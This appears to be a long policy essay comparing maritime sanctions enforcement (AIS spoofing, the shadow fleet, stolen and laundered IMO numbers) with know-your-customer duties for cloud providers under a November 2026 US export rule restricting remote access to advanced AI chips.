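# What maritime sanctions enforcement teaches about know-your-customer rules for cloud compute

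## Background on ship sanctions, AI chips and rented computing

Maritime sanctions enforcement means catching ships that carry forbidden cargoes, mostly oil, and penalising the people behind them. Governments, banks and insurers have years of practice at it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud compute, which require firms that rent out computing power over a network to find out who is renting it, are a much newer idea. They have mattered a great deal in the United States since 19 November 2026, when a rule came into force that restricts the remote supply of advanced AI computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Evaders in both trades lie about who and where they are, which raises the question of whether the methods that catch one will catch the other.

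The tanker Skipper, formerly the Adisa, was already under sanctions when it carried two million barrels of Venezuelan crude towards Cuba. Its operators manipulated its tracking signal to hide the cargo, according to a commentary from UK Finance, the British banking trade body. This takes little effort because large ships broadcast their own position by radio. A crew can broadcast a false position and load at a sanctioned terminal while public tracking maps show the ship elsewhere.

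A Chinese AI developer that American law bars from buying certain chips can rent them abroad instead. In a composite example, a company in a third country has lawfully imported the chips for its data centre. The developer, or a shell company acting for it, opens an account there, pays by the hour and trains its model from home while the chips stay in the data centre. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports without naming firms that actors linked to China have reached cloud services by hiding behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules.

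### What the law forbids, and who enforces it

Sanctions forbid dealing with someone. Export controls forbid sending something.

Governments usually impose sanctions by designation, which means placing a named person, company or ship on a list. People and firms under that government's jurisdiction are then barred from paying, insuring, financing or trading with anyone or anything on the list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main US list. The EU, the UK, the UN and Switzerland keep their own, and a ship can be on one list but not another.

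Some sanctions, most importantly those on Russian crude, leave part of the trade legal. Western firms may carry the oil if its price is under a cap, which in August 2026 was $60 a barrel for the US and $47.60 for the EU, the UK and Canada, as Lin (2026) reported for S&P Global. Russia's main export grade fell to $39.72 on 2 July and was back at $61.475 by 7 August. A Greek tanker could therefore lawfully load a cargo at the July price but not the same oil from the same port at the August price.

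Export controls attach to the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them for commercial technology. Exporters need a licence to send listed items to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. BIS also keeps a list of foreign firms, the Entity List, so the distinction between export controls and sanctions is not strict. Since October 2022, BIS has limited which AI chips China can get, and it has repeatedly changed those limits. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best, and began deciding case by case. According to Tang and Tran, applicants must certify that shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and must disclose who will use the chips remotely.

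That last condition exists because a control on shipments doesn't apply when the chip stays where it is and customers use it remotely. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out this gap in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, three years before the November 2026 rule. In 2023, American cloud firms did not even have to verify who their customers were.

### How a ship is identified

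A ship has four identifiers, and someone evading sanctions can change three of them. The owner can repaint the name and change the flag by registering the ship in a different country, known as the flag state, whose law then governs it. The crew can alter the MMSI, a nine-digit radio identity, or copy one from another vessel. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) number, named after the UN's shipping agency, stays with the ship for life, so it is the one to check against a sanctions list.

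While the United States was trying to seize the tanker Bella 1, the ship hastily took a Russian flag and its new name, Marinera, was marked on the hull by hand, UK Finance reports. Other ships falsely claim a flag without registering. At the start of December 2026, the IMO's database listed 587 such ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet*.

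The radio broadcast is the Automatic Identification System, or AIS, which exists to prevent collisions between ships. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a study of false positions in global shipping data, describes how it works. The IMO requires AIS on vessels above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. Each message carries the ship's identity, including its MMSI, along with its position, speed and course from GPS. Ships send messages every two seconds to three minutes, depending on their class and speed. Anyone with a receiver can listen, and some receivers are on satellites. Sanctions analysts are therefore relying on a system built for safety, which has no built-in way to prove that a message is true.

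A ship can also report a false position unintentionally. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after counterfeit GPS signals misled its navigation, and its AIS track showed a route it never sailed. Raymaker and colleagues reserve the term self-spoofing for cases in which the ship's own GPS works correctly and someone falsifies the AIS message. Skipper was a case of self-spoofing. Analysts distinguish the two partly by checking whether the reported positions of neighbouring ships also jumped.

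### The shadow fleet and its size

The shadow fleet is the tankers that carry sanctioned oil under opaque ownership, mostly without mainstream Western insurance and services. Before 2022 it mainly served Iran and Venezuela. It grew enormously after Russia invaded Ukraine, as the Atlantic Council's *The threats posed by the global shadow fleet* describes. The word "fleet" is slightly misleading, since nobody commands it and no register lists it. Estimates of its size vary by source and by which ships are counted.

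The biggest current figure comes from S&P Global. Lin reports its estimate that, at the end of June 2026, the fleet numbered 2,083 oil tankers, a total that takes in both proven sanctions-breakers and suspected ones, and S&P Global (2026) puts tankers associated with shadow-fleet activity at around 22% of the global fleet, most of them linked to Russian oil. The company set out how it makes such estimates a year earlier, in S&P Global's *Maritime shadow fleet* (2025). It took tankers able to carry at least 27,000 tonnes and sorted them into four tiers:

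- Tier 1: ships under sanctions, or with severe links to Russia, Iran or Venezuela.
- Tier 2: ships with opaque ownership, a past registration in one of those countries, or a place in a fleet where most ships are under sanctions.
- Tier 3: ships with more ordinary owners that have nevertheless traded with Russia since December 2022.
- Tier 4: everything else.

Tiers 1 and 2 together made up the shadow fleet of 940 ships, or 17% of the total. By September 2025 the count was 978 (Lin, 2025, *FACTBOX*).

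The number of ships almost certainly did not double in under a year, although the count rose from 978 to 2,083. If 940 ships were 17% of the world's tankers, S&P was counting about 5,500 tankers in total. If 2,083 ships are 22%, the total is nearer 9,500, assuming that both percentages refer to numbers of ships. The newer count seems to cover many more vessels, presumably smaller ones, and it explicitly includes ships that are only suspected.

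The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has a much narrower count. Its *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) combines cargo-tracking data with ownership and insurance records. It counts a tanker as shadow only if it has no owner, manager or flag in the G7 countries and their allies, and no cover from the International Group, the association of mutual insurers (P&I clubs) that dominates insurance against spills and collisions. In June 2026, 176 of the 325 tankers carrying Russian oil met this test, and 94% of those 176 were more than 15 years old. *THE SHADOW FLEET*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Beefeater Fella (2026), quotes the institute's August figures as 166 out of 258, so the number of shadow tankers fell only slightly while the number of other tankers fell from 149 to 92. The November edition of the KSE Institute's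 *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) still put Russia's seaborne exports of crude and oil products at around 5.4 million barrels a day.

Other totals fall in between. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), puts Russia's shadow fleet at over 700 tankers. These figures do not really contradict each other, because S&P counts every tanker in the world linked to sanctions, including ships that serve Iran or sit idle, whereas KSE counts the ships that loaded in one country in one month. The 2,083 figure is best read as an upper bound, and about 170 as the part of the fleet that moves Russian oil in a given month.

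### AI chips and rented computing

An AI chip is a processor built to do an enormous number of simple calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. "Compute" means computing power. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and they argue that this makes it impractical for most developers to run their own data centres. Developers therefore rent cloud compute, which is computing power supplied over a network by whoever operates the machines. The law often calls this infrastructure as a service. Using chips this way, without taking delivery of them, is called remote access. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour.

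"Whoever operates the machines" can refer to several companies. An investment company may own the chips and lease them out. A second firm runs the building, including its power and cooling. A third, the cloud seller, supplies the software and the brand, and sells time on the machines. A reseller buys a large block of that time and sells it in smaller amounts to end users. All five parties can be in different countries.

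They also know different things. The building operator can see electricity use but may not know any customer's name. The cloud seller knows exactly how many chip-hours an account has used, but the account may belong to the reseller. The reseller has whatever name the end user gave. The cloud seller may also be unable to tell what the computing was for, because some providers offer "confidential compute", which Egan and Heim describe as designed to make it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data.

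### Know-your-customer in banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who a customer is, who owns it and whether its conduct fits what the business knows about it, both before and during the relationship. The modern version grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American law against money laundering that the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 greatly strengthened. Under these laws, Egan and Heim explain, a financial institution must identify its customers, assess their risk and examine the risky ones more closely. It must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company even if the register names someone else, keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government. The standard spread abroad through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. The task force issues 40 recommendations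 for governments to write into their own law and publishes lists of countries that fail to do so.

Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and few institutions complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Customers split up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

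Banks and insurers that serve shipping apply know-your-customer checks to vessels and cargoes, and Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers apply them to compute.

### Ships and cloud accounts side by side

Most parts of maritime sanctions enforcement have a rough counterpart in know-your-customer rules for cloud compute. A radar satellite images the sea by bouncing radio waves off it, so it can find a ship at night, through cloud, and regardless of what the ship's AIS shows. A ship-to-ship transfer pumps oil from one tanker to another at sea, which makes the cargo's origin harder to establish.

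| Role | Shipping | Cloud compute |
|---|---|---|
| The thing under scrutiny | Ship | Customer account |
| Its own account of itself | AIS broadcast | Self-declared data: name, address, stated purpose |
| Evidence that does not rely on its word | Radar satellite | The provider's own usage records |
| Government with direct legal authority | Flag state | Host country of the data centre |
| Outside firm whose product the business needs | Insurer | Chip supplier |
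| Handover that obscures the trail | Ship-to-ship transfer | Resale of computing time |

The third row pairs a radar satellite, which belongs to an outsider, with usage records, which belong to the seller.

Sanctioned ships are easier to find than to stop. Much of the dark fleet's activity is openly visible, and analysts with good data can see most of the rest, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Shipping's Dark Fleet* (2026). The company sells such data, but the satellite record supports its claim. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves authority over a ship with its flag state. Another country's warship may board only on narrow grounds, such as piracy or a suspicion that the ship has no nationality, and carrying sanctioned oil is not one of them. The United States has still seized a small fleet of tankers over the past year, during its operations against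 Venezuela and its war with Iran, but few governments can do that, and listing a ship does not by itself keep it in port. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that 431 of the 596 tankers on the EU's list, or 72%, loaded at a Russian port at least once after the EU had listed them.

Satellites, journalists and foreign navies can observe a tanker, but they cannot see a cloud customer log in. The provider, however, meters every account for billing and, as Tang and Tran point out, can in principle cut off access in real time. Egan and Heim contrast this with exported chips, which the seller cannot take back. An outsider can expose a tanker operator's lies without anyone's permission, but only the provider can see a cloud customer's account, so exposing that customer's lies depends on a firm the customer is paying.

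## What the law requires cloud providers to check

A marine insurer can begin a sanctions check by looking up the ship's IMO number on the American, European and British sanctions lists, and a match is conclusive. The November 2026 rule for cloud providers applies to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters, in China or another arms-embargoed country. No government publishes a list of these companies. The provider has to work out which of its customers the rule covers and how much computing they use. Until recently, American law required it to do neither.

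### How renting chips came under export control

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that selling computing power over a network falls outside the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly. A company could run a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

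The opinions became far more important once BIS began to restrict AI chips in October 2022. At first, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could still buy them through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route with a headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the entity is. D:5 is the export regulations' group of arms-embargoed countries, which has more than 20 members, including China (with Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. The Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a data centre in Singapore.

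In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Each provider would have needed a written programme for collecting a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, e-mail address, telephone number and internet addresses, and for checking that the customer was real. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Companies objected, citing privacy and cost.

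That proposal seems to have stalled. It based its identity checks on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and its training reports on an order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The November 2026 rule does not adopt the proposal, because it amends only the export regulations and the proposal belonged to a separate part of the department's rules. American cloud firms therefore still have no general duty to identify foreign customers, a duty that banks have had for decades.

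BIS moved towards regulating remote access in small steps. In May 2025, it warned in a policy statement that supplying AI training chips to a foreign cloud firm could need a licence. This applied if the supplier knew that the firm would train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered very little ordinary commercial cloud rental.

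In the same month BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips, so exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS did not answer formally until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. The bureau added that bona fide data centre operators need not stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

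In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for H200 exports to China case by case, under a rule that made know-your-customer checks a condition of the licence. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), the final recipient of the chips must use "rigorous" procedures to screen remote users and keep unauthorised parties out. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* advised exporters to prepare by collecting know-your-customer records and listing remote users from the countries that the rule names. The duty came with a particular licence for a particular shipment, so it did not apply to a data centre in Malaysia that had bought its chips without a licence.

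The gap mattered by then because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a May report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). The report added that BIS could already restrict this by attaching conditions to chip exports but had not done so, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

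### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect without waiting for public comments. BIS put it on display on 16 November, it came into force on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

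BIS normally drafts its own rules, and other departments review the drafts. But in its press release, BIS (2026) described this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The press release did not explain why. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury includes OFAC and so has long experience of sanctions on ships, but we can only guess whether that influenced the drafting.

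### When a data centre needs a licence

The core of the rule is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. According to the preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for an entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS will judge applications case by case.

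This control applies regardless of where the data centre is. A data centre in Japan is covered if its customers have strong enough ties to China, but not if they are all Japanese. Some early coverage, including CyberScoop's, wrongly described the restrictions as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

Suppose a Japanese operator orders 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre and has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI company. If the exporter knows about the deal, it needs a licence, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China and 1,000 H100s are above the threshold. As the preamble is worded, the licence requirement covers the chips bound for that data centre, including the 3,000 that other customers will use. That is presumably why the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)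 advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers from the rest.

The obligation can also fall on the operator. If it signs the Singapore subsidiary as a customer a year after the chips arrive, it needs a licence before it starts the service, even though the chips have not moved. This is because the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. Morrison Foerster adds that the control applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale, so it also covers chips bought second-hand.

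Advanced chips remain covered by section 744.24 of the US export rules after a manufacturer in Taiwan has put them into a server. The export rules usually don't apply to a foreign-made product if American content makes up only a small share of its value, an allowance known as *de minimis*, but section 744.24 has no such allowance. The section covers the main categories of advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and the related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

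American jurisdiction over a chip continues wherever the chip goes. A Malaysian operator that has never had an American customer is still subject to BIS's rules as soon as it switches on machines containing such chips. This is a large advantage over ship sanctions, which depend on insurers, banks and ports that have some reason to care about American or European law.

**Existing customers.** A data centre that was already supplying restricted companies above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if it wishes to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". BIS does not specify these restrictions there, but being unable to buy more American chips would seriously threaten almost any operator. The operators whom BIS told in May that they could carry on until further notice have now, in effect, received that notice.

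The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption is awkward to administer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommenders and, as Carnegie Endowment reported, also trains advanced AI models on rented chips abroad. A provider that serves ByteDance under the exemption has to know what each block of chips is being used for. That is harder to establish than where a customer is headquartered, particularly if the provider sells confidential compute, which prevents it from inspecting customers' workloads.

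**Due diligence.** Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This duty is broader than the licence test. If a Chinese fund holds 30% of a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, the company does not meet the test on those facts, but the provider is still supposed to find the stake and then has to judge whether the fund actually controls the company.

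Even a company's headquarters can be hard to determine. Megaspeed is a cloud company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. On 16 November, the day BIS displayed the rule, Stan described Megaspeed as a Singapore company and CyberScoop called it Chinese.

### One customer or all of them?

A "significant volume" of computing means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance, the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules). The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network so that they work as one. Renting 500 chips in each of two buildings therefore doesn't keep a customer under the threshold if the operator runs the buildings as one system, but it may if the buildings are unconnected.

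It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each restricted customer separately or to all restricted customers in the data centre combined. The preamble does not settle this, because BIS refers to computing supplied to "an entity" when it introduces the new section but to "companies" when it summarises the rule and explains later changes of use. Of the two law firms, Wiley describes computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes computing provided to "companies" and lists how to count computing towards the threshold among the points on which industry should comment.

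The rule's stated aim gives some support to the per-customer count. That aim is to keep restricted companies from getting enough power to train or run advanced models, and none of five unrelated firms with 200 chips each has the computing power of one firm with 1,000. But counting per customer would let a single data centre rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese developers, 7,000 chips in all, without a licence. The pooled count also fits the word "aggregate" and the plural "companies" better, though "aggregate" may only mean adding up the chips. BIS probably intends pooling, which is certainly the safer assumption for a provider, but the question will stay open until the bureau answers it.

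A provider has much more to check if the threshold applies to its customers' combined chips than if it applies to each customer separately. With a per-customer count, it could reasonably concentrate on its biggest accounts. If the chips are pooled, the five firms with 200 H100s each come to 15.8 million TPP, and the data centre needs a licence although none of them is anywhere near the limit. The provider then cannot know whether it is below the threshold until it has found out where every sizeable customer's parent is based.

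Like the cloud threshold, the oil price cap depends on a number, but shipowners need to know a price that other people agreed and may have falsified. A cloud provider's own meters show how many chips each account is using, so the cloud threshold is easier to check. The harder task for the provider is establishing who the customer is.

### The threshold in chips and training time

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, and it takes 758 H100s to reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same TPP. For Nvidia's later B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, it is about 334.

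The hardware's speed determines how long it would take to train a given model. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals a peak of 750,000 trillion operations a second. No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they achieve 40% of it, which is about what a well-run large cluster manages, the customer gets 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²² a day.

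DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

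| Training run | Size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A modest language model | 10²⁴ operations | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.788 million chip-hours | 153 days |
| The EU's systemic-risk line | 10²⁵ operations | 386 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 4 years |

The DeepSeek row is chip-hours divided by chips, so it does not depend on the 40% assumption. The other rows do, and at 20% their times would double. Training in 8-bit numbers could cut those times by up to half. Newer chips change little because the threshold limits total speed, so a customer with faster chips can have fewer of them.

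So a restricted company just under the threshold could repeat the final training run of a very good late-2024 model in about five months. That estimate excludes the earlier experiments, which can use more computing than the run itself. The company could not train anything close to today's largest models in a useful time, but 758 H100s can serve a finished model to a large number of users.

TPP measures speed and doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. As the law firms describe the rule, a customer could rent 700 H100s for two years and stay below the threshold, but would cross it by renting 800 for an afternoon. BIS may yet explain "significant volume" in a way that accounts for duration. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate its own costs, 758 chips cost about $1.1 million a month. A provider will know a customer of that size by name, but it may know much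 less about ten customers who each pay $110,000 a month.

### Five countries, whoever the customer is

Under the rule's other main control, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will be diverted elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

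New chips for a cloud provider in Malaysia therefore need a licence even if the provider has no Chinese customers and sells only to local hospitals, which would spare it the data-centre control in section 744.24. An American company building a data centre next door doesn't need the destination licence, but it still has to meet section 744.24 if it rents to restricted customers.

BIS also threatens governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible consequences include import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements and a worse standing in the export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could go on the Entity List. Western governments similarly press flag states to strike shadow-fleet tankers off their registers. BIS has more leverage because a country with a data-centre industry depends on American chips to keep it growing, while a flag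 state earns modest fees from its ships.

Two other parts of the rule concern cloud providers less. One narrows the ways chip factories and packaging firms can show that an advanced chip they are making for a foreign designer does not need a licence. The other formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Disputes over scope and legal basis

Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said it shows that the United States is serious about closing loopholes "China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In the preamble, BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". As policy, the argument is good. If a company may not buy a thousand chips because of what it could do with them, it is hard to see why it should be free to use the same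 chips over a network.

The legal argument is harder because BIS told companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that cloud computing was outside its regulations, and they built data centres and signed customers on that basis. Wiley notes that the new rule narrows that position without overturning it. Renting below the threshold, or on chips the rule does not cover, remains unregulated. BIS gets round its old opinions by regulating the chip. A licence is required to send the chip, or to change what it is for, and the rental contract triggers that requirement. This looks sound for new shipments, and the Carnegie Endowment had already concluded that conditions on chip exports could reach foreign data centres.

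The rule's legal basis is shakier for chips that arrived lawfully years ago. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator could reasonably say that it broke no rule when it bought the machines or when it rented them out. But it would have trouble getting a court to hear this, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the ordinary provisions on judicial review. The Act also exempts BIS from the ordinary provisions on public comment, which leaves lobbying and the comment period as the practical ways to change the rule.

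Other critics support export controls but question how they are drafted. Four days before the rule appeared, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that they believed in some restrictions but that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests". They were referring to the Remote Access Security Act, which was then before Congress.

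That bill would settle much of the argument over legal basis. It would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access itself, meaning a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under American jurisdiction. BIS could then require a licence without a shipment or a change of use. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, still listed it as upcoming legislation on 4 December.

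The bill would also cover chips that stay in the United States, the largest group that the November rule leaves out. Section 744.24 does not apply to them because they have not been exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks these companies have probably been renting chips in the United States too, but suspects that they prefer third countries, because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. The rule may change that preference, because a Beijing developer that needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips in Japan can rent the same number in Virginia without one.

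## Establishing who the customer is

Checking a customer against a list works only if the customer cannot change the identifier the list records. Names are poor identifiers because a firm can change its name quickly and two firms can share one. Ships have a permanent identifier, the IMO number. Cloud providers have no equivalent for their customers and must rely on a few details, most of which are weaker evidence of identity than they seem.

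### The number on the hull

The numbering scheme dates from 1987, and the IMO lists fraud prevention among the scheme's purposes. It became compulsory in 1996 under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and now covers passenger ships of at least 100 gross tons and cargo ships of at least 300. A ship gets its seven-digit number when it is built or first registered. Nobody may reuse the number after the ship is scrapped.

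Owners must also mark the number permanently on the ship. In Britain, the company, the owner and the master all commit a crime if the mark is missing, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice *MGN 660 (M) Special measures to enhance maritime safety for merchant ships*.

Everyone who deals with the ship then uses the same IMO number. The flag state puts it on the certificate of registry. Classification societies, the private bodies that inspect ships and certify them as sound, also use it, and insurers and banks use it to look up ships in commercial databases. The IMO runs a public database too. Under the version of the numbering scheme that the IMO (2025) adopted in December 2025, the database shows whether each ship is "in service", meaning that it has the certificates it needs to sail. It also lists ships that a government has declared fraudulently registered or that the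 UN has sanctioned.

### Copied and stolen identities

*Unmasked* (Boling, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, divides a ship's identity into its entry in the register, its radio broadcasts and its physical appearance. Investigators usually catch a false identity because these three don't match.

A copied MMSI is often the easiest to spot. If two ships broadcast the same radio identity at once, a tracking map shows one ship in two places, or jumping between them. The copy is harder to spot when the other ship has stopped using the number. In 2020 the New Konk, a tanker in North Korea's fuel trade, sailed the East China Sea under the MMSI of another ship, the Mouson 328, which had moved to a new one. According to The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, UN experts recognised the New Konk in satellite images by its dimensions and shape.

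Other operators take the IMO number of a scrapped ship. In April 2026, a tanker using the name Bow Clipper began passing back and forth through the Strait of Hormuz. A yard in India had broken up the real Bow Clipper, which had belonged to the Norwegian company Odfjell, in 2025. According to The Maritime Executive's *Zombie Tankers Are Avoiding Detection in Port State Inspections* (2026), the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the tracking firm TankerTrackers.com identified the tanker as the Rich Starry, a Chinese-owned ship of about the same size that the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2023. Teige (2026), in *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship’s ID*, checked both IMO numbers in a commercial database. The Rich Starry's own number produced a sanctions match, but the scrapped ship's did not.

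So a clean result only means that the number is clean. Someone still has to check that it belongs to the ship.

Port inspectors can board a ship and still let it sail under a false identity. *'Zombie tankers' with stolen identities passed Malaysian port checks eight times* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that NRK reviewed three years of inspection records and found 28 inspections of ships using the identities of 17 scrapped vessels. Twenty took place in China and eight in Malaysia, and none led to a detention. One of the ships, the Tirex, was under American sanctions for alleged links to Yemen's Houthi rebels when inspectors in Malacca let it go in June 2025 under the name Pepperoni. NRK suggests that the papers may have been expert forgeries. But forged papers do not change the IMO's database, where a one-minute search would show that a ship had been scrapped if someone had reported it. Malaysia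 has opened an internal investigation.

At least ten of the stolen identities came from ships with Norwegian owners, and the Norwegian Shipowners' Association wants the IMO to address the thefts, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* (2026).

### How the Kingsway came back as another ship

In the hardest cases, the IMO's contractor has issued a genuine IMO number for a ship that does not exist. Boling and colleagues call this vessel identity laundering. The operators present an old ship as one that has never had a number, then sail it under the new record. By 2021 C4ADS had found 11 ships in such schemes, out of a world fleet of about 60,000, but that count leaves out schemes that went undetected.

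In December 2017 the UN Security Council barred the tanker Kingsway from ports worldwide for passing fuel to a North Korean ship at sea. The next month Taiwan turned it away from Kaohsiung, along with the Twins Bull, a tanker under the same management. Both ships stopped broadcasting. Satellite images later showed them anchored off Singapore, and in an image from 10 February 2018 the Kingsway's grey deck was partly green.

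In July the two ships began broadcasting again nearby as the Alpha and the Uni Wealth, each with a new IMO number. The companies behind both names were Chinese and had no record of owning or managing any other ship. That October, in the Taiwanese port of Keelung, the ships swapped their new identities with each other. Boling and colleagues think the operators were correcting a mistake. The Kingsway is 107.2 metres long, which is about five metres more than the Alpha's registered length but close to the Uni Wealth's 108 metres.

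During the swap, both ships broadcast the same IMO number for two days. Two ships never have a legitimate reason to do this, and Boling and colleagues argue that the port, or the Mongolian registry that had flagged both ships, should have caught it.

The Twins Bull's false number lasted until May 2020, when its status in the IMO's records changed to "never existed". The Kingsway's false identity, Shun Fa, was more successful. Under that name the ship spent a month at Kaohsiung in January 2021, three years after the port had expelled it. South Korean authorities did not detain it until May 2021, at Busan.

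| What is false | What a sanctions search finds | What exposes the ship |
|---|---|---|
| MMSI copied from another ship | The other ship's record | One ship in two places, or the wrong size and shape |
| IMO number of a scrapped ship | A clean record for a ship that no longer exists | The scrapping record, or the ship's age and size |
| IMO number obtained by fraud | A clean record for a ship that never existed | Satellite images from before and after the change |

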